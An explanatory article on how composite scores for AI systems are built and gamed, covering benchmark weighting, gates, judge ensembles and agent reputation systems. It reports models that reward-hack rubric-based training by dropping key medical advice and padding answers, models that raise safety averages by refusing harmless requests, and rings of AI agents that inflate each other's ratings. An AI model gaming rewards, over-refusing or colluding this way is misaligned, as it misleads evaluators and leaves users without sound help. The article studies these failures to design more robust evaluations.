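BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, overlapped almost completely. The correlation between models' ranks on the two was 0.96. Each had a sixth of the weight, so together they gave a third of the weight to whatever they both measure. Leaving out MMLU-Pro hardly changed ED but dropped the leading model to fourth place. IFEval, a test of following instructions, contributed the most information that the other benchmarks didn't.

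Sha and Zhao also drew 10,000 random sets of weights. The leader changed in 38% of them, and 23 different models came first at least once. When the weights stayed close to equal, the leader still changed in 12% of draws. The official leader beat nine in ten models on MATH, a set of competition problems, but it ranked 441st, so a buyer looking for mathematical ability would have had hundreds of better choices. The middle of the ranking was more stable than the top. Without MMLU-Pro, nine of the first ten models stayed in the top ten.

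These results depend on the choice of models. Bigger models tend to be better at everything, so different abilities look like one when a leaderboard includes models of very different sizes. With only six combined scores, ED also misses variety within each benchmark. Using 43 finer-grained scores for 188 of the models, Sha and Zhao obtained an ED of 4.5. They recommend ED as a quick check for redundancy, not as a literal count of abilities.

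The double weight matters for gaming because a developer who finds a way to raise the skill that BBH and MMLU-Pro share can gain twice as much as from a separate skill with the same nominal weight. But a shortcut may work on only one of the tests, even though existing models' scores on them are highly correlated. Memorising MMLU-Pro questions, for example, would raise that score but probably not the BBH score. An evaluator can therefore keep both tests, give the pair a single weight, and investigate any model whose two scores suddenly diverge. The OECD handbook also advises against removing correlated indicators on statistical grounds alone, since they may represent different aspects of the concept being measured.

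### Components that pull in opposite directions

Other components conflict, so systems that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. Averaging them hides the conflict, which is a particular problem for safety scores because a model can avoid harmful answers by refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined eight safety benchmarks using the answers of 192 language models. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates each question's difficulty, how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers, and each test-taker's ability. The researchers estimated each model's ability separately for each benchmark, then looked for common factors behind the eight abilities in the 134 models with complete results.

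A single factor explained 47% of the variation, too little to justify one overall safety score. Three factors explained 77%. The researchers interpret them as strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and the handling of context-dependent harm, but say their data are not clear enough to tell whether there are two factors or three.

The conflict is within the first factor. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. A plain average of all eight benchmarks gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones.

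The researchers classify five of the eight tests as measures of refusing harmful requests, and only one, OR-Bench-Hard, as a measure of excessive refusal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that a model can raise its overall safety score simply by refusing indiscriminately. Suppose a developer makes a model more cautious, so that it gains 6 points on each of the five tests, loses 20 on OR-Bench-Hard, and scores the same on the other two. Its average rises by 1.25 points, even though it becomes much less useful for ordinary questions.

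Correcting the weights would remove the double counting but not the conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Sha and Zhao prove that if two standardised scores have correlation ρ, no weighted sum of them can have a correlation above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both. For the correlations between −0.67 and −0.77, this limit is between 0.41 and 0.34. No positive weights produce a ranking that is a good guide to both behaviours, so an evaluator who cares about both has to report them separately.

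Whether two benchmarks conflict can depend on which models are compared. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64 between scores on MATH and MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories, among 188 well-known models, but about +0.5 across the whole leaderboard. Someone choosing between models of similar size may therefore face a trade-off that isn't visible in the full ranking.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

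The published weights of the Intelligence Index make it possible to calculate how much one more solved task adds to a model's total on a scale of 100:

| Category | Benchmark | Weight | Tasks | Index points per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | 91 | depends on rating |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 | 0.008 |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 | 0.05 |
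| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 | 0.11 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | 0.15 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 70 | 0.21 |
| Science | CritPt v2 | 10% | 40 | 0.25 |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | 3,000 | 0.003 for accuracy |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 | 0.01 |

The index weights its categories equally, but not its tasks. Solving one more CritPt problem in every attempt adds as much as answering 25 more HLE-Diamond questions correctly. Ten leaked CritPt answers could add 2.5 index points, so protecting CritPt's 40 problems is especially important. A developer without leaked answers may find easier gains elsewhere, since CritPt uses only the hard part of a larger set. Developers can train on the questions in GDP.pdf and HLE-Diamond, which together carry 15% of the weight, because those questions are not private.

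Normalisation determines how much a gain on one test counts relative to a gain on another. AA-Briefcase, which tests long office projects, is scored with an Elo rating, an estimate of strength based on head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. An extra 100 Elo points therefore adds 5 percentage points to the component and 0.75 points to the index, as much as a gain of 5 percentage points on FrontierCode. If the company had divided by 1,000, the same Elo gain would have counted twice as much.

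Accuracy on AA-Omniscience's factual questions makes up 10% of the index, and avoiding hallucinations, meaning confident false answers, makes up another 5%. A model that declined every question would earn all 5 points for avoiding hallucinations but none of the 10 for accuracy. The heavier weight on accuracy discourages refusing everything, but a developer still has to decide how cautious to make the model, and the two weights influence which level of caution scores best.

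Some of the component benchmarks use gates or panels of judges, which limit particular kinds of gaming within those benchmarks. The index is still fully compensatory across benchmarks, so a high score on one can offset a low score on another. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that the index may not suit every use, and reports visual reasoning, speech and multilingual ability separately.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

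The Epoch Capabilities Index, described in Epoch AI's *Overview*, combines 41 benchmarks into one scale without hand-set weights. If the same models score highly on one benchmark and poorly on another, the second is probably harder. Estimates of benchmark difficulty then make it possible to compare models that never took the same test.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score:

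expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the benchmark results and publishes each model's capability with a 90% interval. It fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

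WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more capability points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore measures a model's capability more precisely near 145.4, but provides little information about models far above or below that level.

These estimates replace fixed weights. Under the formula, the influence of one extra point on a benchmark is roughly proportional to the benchmark's slope divided by the variance of its noise. If WeirdML and ARC-AGI were equally noisy, a point gained on ARC-AGI would move a model's estimated capability about 2.6 times as far as a point gained on WeirdML. Someone gaming the index would therefore look for benchmarks that have steep slopes and little noise and are cheap to train for. Because Epoch AI estimates the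 noise from the results, a benchmark loses influence if only some developers train for it and its scores stop matching the general pattern. If nearly all developers train for it, its scores may remain consistent and the method may not detect the training.

Developers can also influence which results enter the calculation. In its *FAQ*, Epoch AI accepts that developers may publish only their best scores. It reduces the effect by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards. To qualify for the index, a model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Epoch AI still expects to overestimate some models that developers have optimised for benchmarks. On the index's main page, it cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates the lead of proprietary models.

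### How World Bank staff raised a country's rank

World Bank staff deliberately manipulated the bank's *Doing Business* index, which ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), which the bank's board commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale, describes how staff changed China's result in October 2017, when the bank was negotiating with its member countries for more capital.

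The finished report ranked China 85th, seven places lower than the year before. Under pressure from senior management, the staff considered several ways to improve its rank, each at a different step in building the index. Adding Hong Kong's data would have lifted China to 70th, but management rejected this for political reasons. Using the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's scores instead of their weighted average would have helped other countries too.

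A small group then searched for data points that were open to "reasonable question" and could be changed with the "least damage" to the rest of the report. The group changed three, on starting a business, legal rights in borrowing, and paying taxes. One involved a law unique to China, so reassessing it could not affect any other country's score. Together the changes raised China's score by nearly one point and returned the country to 78th, its rank the previous year. Machen and colleagues stress that they do not allege improper conduct by Chinese officials.

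Because the index added its components together, the staff could raise the total with whichever changes were easiest to defend. Many countries had similar scores, so less than a point made a difference of seven places. Publishing a range of plausible ranks would have made the exact position less valuable.

The staff made their changes after the data had been reviewed. In December 2020 the World Bank published corrections for four countries and an internal audit (World Bank, 2020). It ended the report in September 2021 (World Bank, 2021).

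### The case for a single number

Anyone choosing one system must weigh its strengths and weaknesses, and a published formula at least opens that weighing to criticism. The OECD handbook adds that a composite is easier to understand than a long list of indicators and makes it easier for the public to hold governments to account. With a list, each developer can point to a different indicator that favors its own system. Critics of composites answer that the weights are arbitrary and that builders should stop once they have a good set of indicators, without combining them.

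Long-term comparison is a stronger argument for a composite index. New models soon saturate most benchmarks, while the newest benchmarks are too hard for older models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the Epoch index, notes that GPT-2 and its much weaker predecessor would both score zero on the difficult test FrontierMath. A common scale lets researchers compare models from different years using whichever tests were informative at the time.

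It also works when many results are missing. The paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so more than 80% of the possible model-benchmark combinations were missing. A simple average of each model's scores would mostly reflect whether it had taken easy or hard tests. Estimating difficulty corrects for this, unless developers chose which results to omit.

Ho and colleagues checked their scale against METR's time horizons, which measure a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a human. Their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while the typical single benchmark explained 62%. Some agreement is expected because both measures rise from one generation of models to the next, but the difference suggests that combining benchmarks adds useful information.

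Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption that one number can describe a model is false, though it may still be a reasonable approximation. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and a median of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and the index. The second figure is high partly because the index uses those same benchmarks. The lowest correlation with the index was 0.46, so the overall score is a poor guide to some abilities.

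Specialisation explains some of these exceptions. Claude models did better on a software-repair benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test involving images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* offers separate indices for fields such as software engineering and mathematics, each using only benchmarks from its own field. A buyer who needs a coding assistant can start with the software engineering index.

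Combining many tests also limits how much someone can gain by gaming any one of them. Memorising every GDP.pdf question would add at most 5 points to the Intelligence Index. This protection is weaker if several components reward the same shortcut, and it doesn't help a user who depends on one particular ability. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that an average can stay the same while the individual results that matter for a later decision change. Systems A and B both average 70, so a buyer would need their separate scores to see that B fails nearly all of one kind of task.

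## How multi-factor trust scores limit trade-offs between factors

Some products sold as trust scores hide a serious weakness in the same way. FutureAGI's *What Is a Trust Score?* describes a tool for scoring AI answers, using a financial chatbot as an example. The chatbot's trust score is a weighted average, with weights of 0.3 for groundedness (whether the source material supports the answer), 0.2 for the relevance of that material, 0.2 for content safety, and 0.15 each for bias and harmful advice. A chatbot with zero on content safety and full marks on everything else scores 0.8. The tool also reports the five separate scores, but the release threshold applies to the overall score.

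Raising the threshold for the average score is a poor way to exclude systems with one weak component. Suppose five components have equal weights, and a buyer wants a score of at least 0.5 on each. A system that scores 0.49 on one component and 1 on the other four averages 0.898. A threshold of 0.9 would exclude it, but would also exclude a system that scores 0.85 on every component.

Scores outside the software industry can have the same problem. The *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*, which covers AI for inspecting welds, measures six attributes and shows all six results beside the total, but the total is still a weighted mean. Robustness has a weight of 25%, so a system with no robustness can still score 75 out of 100. The protocol penalizes a missed defect 100 times as heavily as a false alarm, but this penalty makes up only 40% of the performance attribute, which has a weight of 30%.

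### Building a score step by step

Suppose a bank is choosing an agent to answer customers' questions. It first lists the qualities it needs and decides which ones other strengths cannot make up for. It then looks for a separate source of evidence for each, ideally one that the developer does not control. Two results from the same judge model are not separate sources, even if they have different names.

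The bank might end up with this profile:

| Factor | Source of evidence | Result | Lower bound | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | The bank's own unpublished questions | 460 of 500 correct | 90% | 80% |
| Safety | Attacks by an outside security firm | 297 of 300 resisted | 97% | 95% |
| Robustness | A limited trial with real customers | 180 of 200 handled well | 86% | 75% |
| Quality of evidence | Staff who regrade a sample by hand | agreement of 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

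The bank applies the gates before averaging, and if the agent misses one, it gets no total, however well it does on the others. If it clears all four, the bank can combine the lower bounds of the first three factors, for example with a geometric mean, which gives 91. The fourth factor serves only as a gate because reliable grading doesn't make an agent better.

The agreement figure in the last row is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes a minimum alpha of 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system may be deployed. Of the 55 papers on evaluating agents that Caban surveyed, 26 gave no measure of agreement that corrects for chance, so they could not show that they meet this standard. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different problems, so the share in the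 whole field may be lower.

### Thin and self-reported evidence

A lower bound is a value that the true rate probably exceeds, here with 95% confidence. Using it prevents a short test from looking as convincing as a long one. If the security firm had tried only 20 attacks and the agent had resisted them all, the observed rate would be 100% but the lower bound would be only 86%. This is because an agent that resists 86% of attacks has about a one in twenty chance of resisting all 20. Even with no failures, an agent needs 59 tests to clear a 95% gate. The bank's profile should therefore distinguish an agent that failed the safety test from one that has not yet taken enough tests.

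The bank should further penalize results that a developer reports about its own system. It could multiply them by 0.8, or refuse to accept them for the safety gate. The bank has to estimate the right discount, which it can do by repeating a sample of the developer's tests and comparing the results.

A penalty for poor evidence has to lower the factor's score, not its weight. Suppose a system scores 0.3 on safety, which has a weight of 0.2, and 0.9 on everything else. Its weighted average is 0.78. If the evaluator distrusts the safety evidence and halves its weight, the average rises to 0.83, so the developer gains from having poor evidence about the system's worst factor. If the evaluator halves the safety score instead, the average falls to 0.75.

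The last step is to publish the profile beside the total, including the number of tests and who ran them. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a score with many of these features. The score is a weighted geometric mean of ten abilities, so a zero on any ability with nonzero weight makes the total zero. A system reaches a level only if it clears that level's thresholds, and its report includes a table of the individual results with confidence intervals.

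Chojecki's robot safety score shows how a gate differs from a heavy penalty. The score starts at 1 and loses points for incidents per 100 hours of operation, with a weight of 20 for critical ones. With this penalty alone, one critical incident in 10,000 hours would lower the score by only 0.2. Chojecki adds a gate that sets the safety score to zero after any critical incident, which also sets the total to zero. However, the safety score is part of the ability to act in the physical world, which has no weight for software agents, so a coding agent could cause serious damage without triggering the gate.

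### Gates in the Intelligence Index

Several components of the Intelligence Index contain gates, such as FrontierCode's blocking checks and the guardrails in AutomationBench-AA, the benchmark of office workflows. The guardrails hold at the start of a task, and Artificial Analysis checks that they still hold at the end. If they do, the agent's score is the share of objectives it completed, so three out of ten gets 30%. An agent that breaks a guardrail gets nothing, even if it completed nine of the ten.

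GDP.pdf, which tests answers about long documents, is even stricter and passes an answer only if it meets every criterion for its task. The 100 tasks have 1,275 criteria, or about 13 each, so a model that meets each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about half the tasks. This rule suits tasks where one wrong figure makes the answer useless, but it gives no credit for an answer that is useful despite a small omission.

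All these gates apply to single tasks, not to the model as a whole. A model that breaks a guardrail in one in ten workflows loses at most a tenth of its AutomationBench score, or half a point on the index. A buyer who cannot accept such a model needs a separate limit on how often a model breaks guardrails.

### Why factors that err together add little

Having several factors protects a score from error only if the errors differ. Suppose n factors each estimate the same quality, their errors have the same variance s², and any two errors have a correlation of r. The variance of their average combines n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n². It therefore equals:

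s² × (1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r)

If five factors have uncorrelated errors, the variance of their average is 20% of one factor's variance. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, it is 68%, and adding more factors with the same correlation cannot bring it below 60%. The correlation between scores can differ from the correlation between errors. Safety and capability scores may rise together because better models are both safer and more capable, even if the two tests share no error. The tests might share error if one judge model graded both.

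*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) expresses the same relationship as an effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)r). By this formula, the five factors in the example are worth about 1.5 independent ones.

Real judges can be similarly redundant. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more similarly correlated judges could not raise that figure above about 2.6.

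The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If the judges had been just as accurate individually but made independent errors, their majority vote would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some answers counted as wrong may be reasonable readings. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. An evaluator who doesn't know in advance which judge is best may still prefer a panel, because it limits the damage from choosing a bad judge.

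Agreement among judges cannot reveal an error they all share. If every judge gives long answers five points too many, the scores look the same as they would if long answers really were five points better. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that an evaluator needs an external anchor, meaning evidence that neither the system nor its judges produced. The anchor must also be accurate, because random noise in it looks just like an error that all the judges share.

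More complex ways of combining judges' scores have not solved this problem. Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems, and checked the chosen answers against the known solutions. None of the six rules they tried, which included taking the lowest score and giving less weight to judges with correlated errors, clearly beat a plain average. Averaging all five judges' scores led to a correct choice 2.8 percentage points more often than relying on one judge. The language model that wrote the answers was weak, and only 41% of the problems had any correct answer to choose, so the test could easily have missed small differences between the rules.

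### Early experiments on combined rewards

Researchers have also tested combined scores as rewards for training language models or choosing among their answers. These uses put more pressure on a scoring rule than an ordinary evaluation does, because they automatically search for high scores.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) built on the experiments by Gao and colleagues. They trained five small reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, and used a larger model with 7 billion parameters as the gold standard. In some runs they mislabelled a quarter of the training examples to imitate disagreement among people. They compared three ways to combine the five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

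When the researchers selected the best of up to 12,500 answers, the two cautious rules kept the gold score from declining. The plain average did not when the labels were noisy, because one reward model that badly overrates an answer can still raise the average. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline, but preventing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the final quality.

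*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion using real human preferences. It compared a group of five reward models that were pretrained separately with a group of five that shared the same pretraining, the first stage of training on general text. Each group was used to pick the best of several summaries of an online post, and a larger reward model compared that pick with a summary from the original language model. The separately pretrained group's picks won 90% of comparisons, those of the group with shared pretraining won 87.3%, and those of single reward models won 85.3% on average.

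Even reward models that were pretrained separately shared some errors. After reinforcement learning against the group, the share of a chatbot's answers containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the human preference data. In the summarising task, summaries doubled in length. All five reward models gave higher scores to these features, so averaging could not remove the bias. Taking the lowest score helps when at least one model marks down a fault, and here none did. Coste and colleagues may have got better results because the labelling mistakes in their experiment were random and would not have taught the reward models a consistent preference of this kind.

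Combining rewards for different qualities also raises the problem of how to weight them. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied rewards that combine several simpler reward models. Beyond some point, a higher score from any of these models no longer means better text. The researchers found that this point depends on how strongly the models correlate, so testing each one alone can give the wrong value. Their method adjusts the weights during training to keep each score within its useful range.

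This amounts to a ceiling on each factor, which removes the incentive to push a score beyond the range in which it is meaningful. A gate instead sets a floor, so that high scores on other factors can't hide a failure. More recent training methods also use floors. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes training that maximises one main objective and requires a minimum level on each of the others.

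### Checklists as rewards

The newest experiments use rubrics, which are checklists that an LLM judge applies one criterion at a time. A formula, usually a weighted sum, then turns the verdicts into a reward. In a medical experiment, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. The paper attributes this to gaps in the rubric, which rewarded complete answers but did not penalize faults such as irrelevance and wordiness.

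*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether the formula was also at fault by changing how the criteria were combined while keeping their wording the same. It is the most direct experiment on compensability so far. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to answer medical questions, then measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral. Another LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded both.

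| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups, each all-or-nothing | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with added failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| One group for everything | 33.5 | 36.9 |
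| One overall verdict on the original checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Under the weighted sum, the model learned to collect easy points. Before training, the researchers had edited some answers to see how the reward changed. Mentioning an extra item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. An answer could therefore drop that advice, add a medical term and still score higher.

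Changing the weights did not help. Grouping the same criteria, and counting a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. This is good evidence that letting criteria offset each other caused part of the damage. It is weaker evidence for strict gates, because partial credit for each group and a single verdict on the whole checklist worked about as well. None of these three methods gave points for a criterion on its own.

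Every trained version in the table also remained far below the untrained model on appropriateness. The score still added the groups together, so the model could gain by covering more topics, and its answers grew to about three times their original length. The harm occurred only in certain kinds of task. In writing tasks, the ordinary weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

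Other recent methods combine a sum with explicit gates. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the whole reward by zero if an answer violates any rule against gaming. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives zero if an answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or if it only partly meets two of them. The second condition prevents a model from doing just enough on every essential criterion and earning the rest of its points elsewhere.

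### Losses along an evaluation pipeline

The stages of an evaluation can also compound each other's errors. Caban models the evaluation of an agent as three stages: choosing the tasks, simulating the users the agent deals with, and grading the results. Each stage has a validity between 0 and 1, and the validity of the whole is at most their product:

V ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid information, the product is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%. Averaging the three factors would give 75%, which is much too high. Because the factors are multiplied, excellent grading cannot make up for badly chosen tasks.

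The calculation assumes that the losses are independent, and Caban presents it as a conceptual bound, not a theorem. Without independence, the result could be higher or lower. Suppose the three figures are the shares of tasks that each stage leaves sound. As many as 70% of tasks may survive all three stages if the same tasks go wrong at each, but only 25% survive if different tasks go wrong each time. Caban also warns that when one company's models write the tasks, play the users and grade the results, shared biases can make each stage look better than it is.

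Caban applied the model to five versions of well-known agent benchmarks. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, agents that did nothing had passed 38% of the airline tasks, so Caban set V₁ at 0.62. Comparisons between simulated and real users gave a V₂ of 0.88 for speakers of standard American English and 0.80 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Multiplying the first two stages gives 0.55 for the first group and 0.50 for the second. These figures are rough, partly because Caban combines a failure rate from airline tasks with user data from retail tasks.

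Caban could not find a suitable V₃ for any of the five. Most use a program to grade results, and a program gives the same result the same grade every time, even when the grade is wrong. Agreement between graders therefore does not show whether the program is accurate, and the evaluator has to compare its grades with those given by people. Until someone does, the model is useful for finding untested stages but cannot correct a published score.

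### What gates cost

Gates reject some sound systems as well as weak ones. If each of ten gates wrongly fails 5% of sound systems, and these errors are independent, about 40% of sound systems (1 − 0.95¹⁰) will fail at least one gate. The share is smaller if the same systems tend to fail several gates. Letting developers try again reduces wrongful rejections, but it also helps weak systems pass. A weak system with a 20% chance of passing a gate has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts. It therefore makes sense to reserve gates for the few failures that high scores on other factors should not offset.

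Lower bounds make wrongful rejection more likely when there are few tests. An agent that truly resists 97% of attacks exceeds the bank's 95% gate, but with 59 tests it needs a perfect record to pass, which it will achieve only 17% of the time. With 1,000 tests it would pass about 94% of the time. Small developers may not be able to pay for that many, so the bank may have to choose between funding the tests itself and accepting more uncertainty.

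A gate also gives developers little reason to improve an agent once it is just above the threshold. An agent gains nothing at the bank's safety gate by resisting 99% of attacks instead of 96%, so a developer with limited time will work on something else. The bank also counts safety in the total, which preserves some reward for further improvement. An agent just below the threshold gains a great deal from a small forged improvement, so the evidence for a gate has to be especially hard to fake.

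A single gate that covers everything also provides little information about progress. In the one-group version of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the model produced a set of answers to each question during training. In about two thirds of these sets, every answer received the same reward, so the model could not learn from them which answer was better. A buyer faces a similar problem when every candidate fails an all-or-nothing test, since the result doesn't show which came close.

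Finally, developers find it hard to contest a rule they cannot see or understand. If an agent gets no total, its developer needs to know which gate the agent missed and on what evidence, especially if an LLM judge made the decision. Secrecy makes gaming harder, but the bank can publish its gates and formula while keeping the test questions private. After a failure, the bank can show the developer the relevant cases, hear an appeal and replace the questions it has revealed.

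Randomly selecting criteria also makes a public rule harder to game. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) keeps the whole checklist but varies which criteria count towards the reward during training. An evaluator who borrows this idea should still apply every gate in every round, because a system could otherwise pass in a round that omits a gate it would have failed.

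## Trust scores built from ratings and payments between agents

The bank in the earlier example can commission tests before it chooses an agent. But when an AI agent wants to buy a one-cent translation from an unknown agent, any useful test would cost more than the translation. The buyer has to rely on the experience of others, as shown by ratings from earlier customers or records of who paid whom.

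Rating systems usually forbid sellers to rate themselves. This rule works where opening an account requires something scarce, such as a passport. On a public blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can write to, an account is only a cryptographic key. Anyone can generate thousands of keys for free, so a seller can rate itself from another account.

### EigenTrust and the closed ring

One improvement is to give more weight to ratings from agents that are themselves trusted. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina proposed the best-known method of this kind, EigenTrust, in 2003, to help users of file-sharing networks avoid people who offered corrupted files. Each agent divides one unit of endorsement among the agents it has dealt with, according to how satisfied it was. The trust scores t then solve:

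t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + a·p

Row i of the table C shows how agent i divides its endorsement, and t lists the agents' trust scores, which add up to 1. Multiplying Cᵀ (C with its rows and columns swapped) by t adds up the endorsements each agent receives, each weighted by the giver's trust score. The operator chooses p, a starting distribution that usually favours a few agents it already trusts, and a is the weight of p in the result.

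Now suppose that a ring of accounts endorse only each other, and that none of them has a share of p. Let T be their total trust, and let x be the trust that honest agents direct to the ring through their endorsements. Since the ring passes none of its trust to outsiders:

T = (1 − a)(T + x), so T = x(1 − a)/a

At a = 0.15, the ring's total trust is 5.7x. An honest agent that received the same endorsements would score 0.85x if its own endorsements never led back to it.

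Two accounts can form a ring and inflate their scores by endorsing only each other. If account A also receives the honest endorsements, A ends up with 3.1x and account B with 2.6x. A's score is 3.6 times what it would have been without the ring, even though neither account has rated itself. Raising a weakens the effect (at a = 0.5 the two accounts together get only x), but it also makes every score depend more on the operator's initial choices.

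A ring with no honest endorsements and no share of p receives no trust. An operator who has no list of trusted agents may spread p evenly over all accounts, in which case the ring's total trust is its share of p plus x(1 − a)/a. Someone who adds 1,000 accounts to a network of 1,000 honest agents would then receive at least half of all the trust without any honest endorsements.

### Which rules can resist Sybil identities

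Other reputation rules share this weakness with EigenTrust. A rule is symmetric if it computes scores only from the pattern of endorsements and no account is trusted in advance. Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric rule can resist Sybil identities, apart from trivial ones such as giving every agent the same score. An attacker can copy the entire network using its own accounts. The copy of the best-rated agent then occupies the same position as the original, so a symmetric rule has to score them equally.

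Asymmetric rules start from a particular trusted agent and measure how much trust can reach others through chains of endorsements. Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which such rules resist Sybil identities. Maximum flow, for example, treats endorsements as pipes of limited width and calculates how much trust could flow from the trusted agent to another. An attacker can add any number of pipes between its own accounts, but this doesn't widen the pipes that lead to them from honest agents.

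A trusted starting point is necessary, but it doesn't prevent gaming by itself. EigenTrust has one when the operator chooses p carefully, but the ring still multiplies any trust it receives from honest agents.

### Combining popularity with competence

*Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes AgentRank-UC, an algorithm that ranks AI agents using two equations of the same kind. One ranks agents by how often others call on them, and the other by how well they perform, based on callers' reports of success, quality, delay, cost and risk. The algorithm combines the two results with a weighted geometric mean, so an agent that is popular but performs badly scores poorly.

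The paper proves that a ring's share of the usage ranking is at most (1 − a) + a × (its share of p). This is a weak guarantee, since at a = 0.15 a ring with a tenth of p could hold up to 86.5% of the total. The paper's bound for the combined score is also weak. In a market of 100 agents where ten collude, p is spread evenly, both rankings are weighted equally, and the ring has a tenth of the competence score, the bound allows the ring up to 89% of the total.

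The actual share may be far lower. In a simulation by Krishanamachari and Rajesh, a ring of mediocre agents that kept calling each other gained much less from the combined score than from the usage ranking. However, the simulation drew each reported outcome from the agents' true abilities, and the proof for the combined score also assumes that collusion does not change the competence ranking. In a real market, members of a ring could report perfect service from each other.

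The proposed safeguards are only partly effective against collusion. Digital signatures show who sent a report but don't prove that it is true. The called agent can confirm the number of calls, but a colluding agent will confirm a false number. Random audits of 1% to 5% of the reports would help if auditors demanded proof from secure hardware, but would help much less if they only compared the two colluders' records. The published ranking also steers callers towards highly ranked agents, so a false rank can attract real use. Evaluations can form a similar loop through training data and judges.

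### An open registry of agents

ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains, went live on Ethereum in January 2026. It has one registry for agents' identities and another for ratings. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base up to 13 May 2026, a total of 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 ratings. Depending on the chain, only 3% to 15% of the agents had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

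The researchers set four conditions that an average rating must meet before anyone can rely on it:

- The ratings measure the same quality on the same scale.
- A minority of hostile ratings cannot move the average wherever the attacker likes.
- Each rating reflects a real interaction that others can verify.
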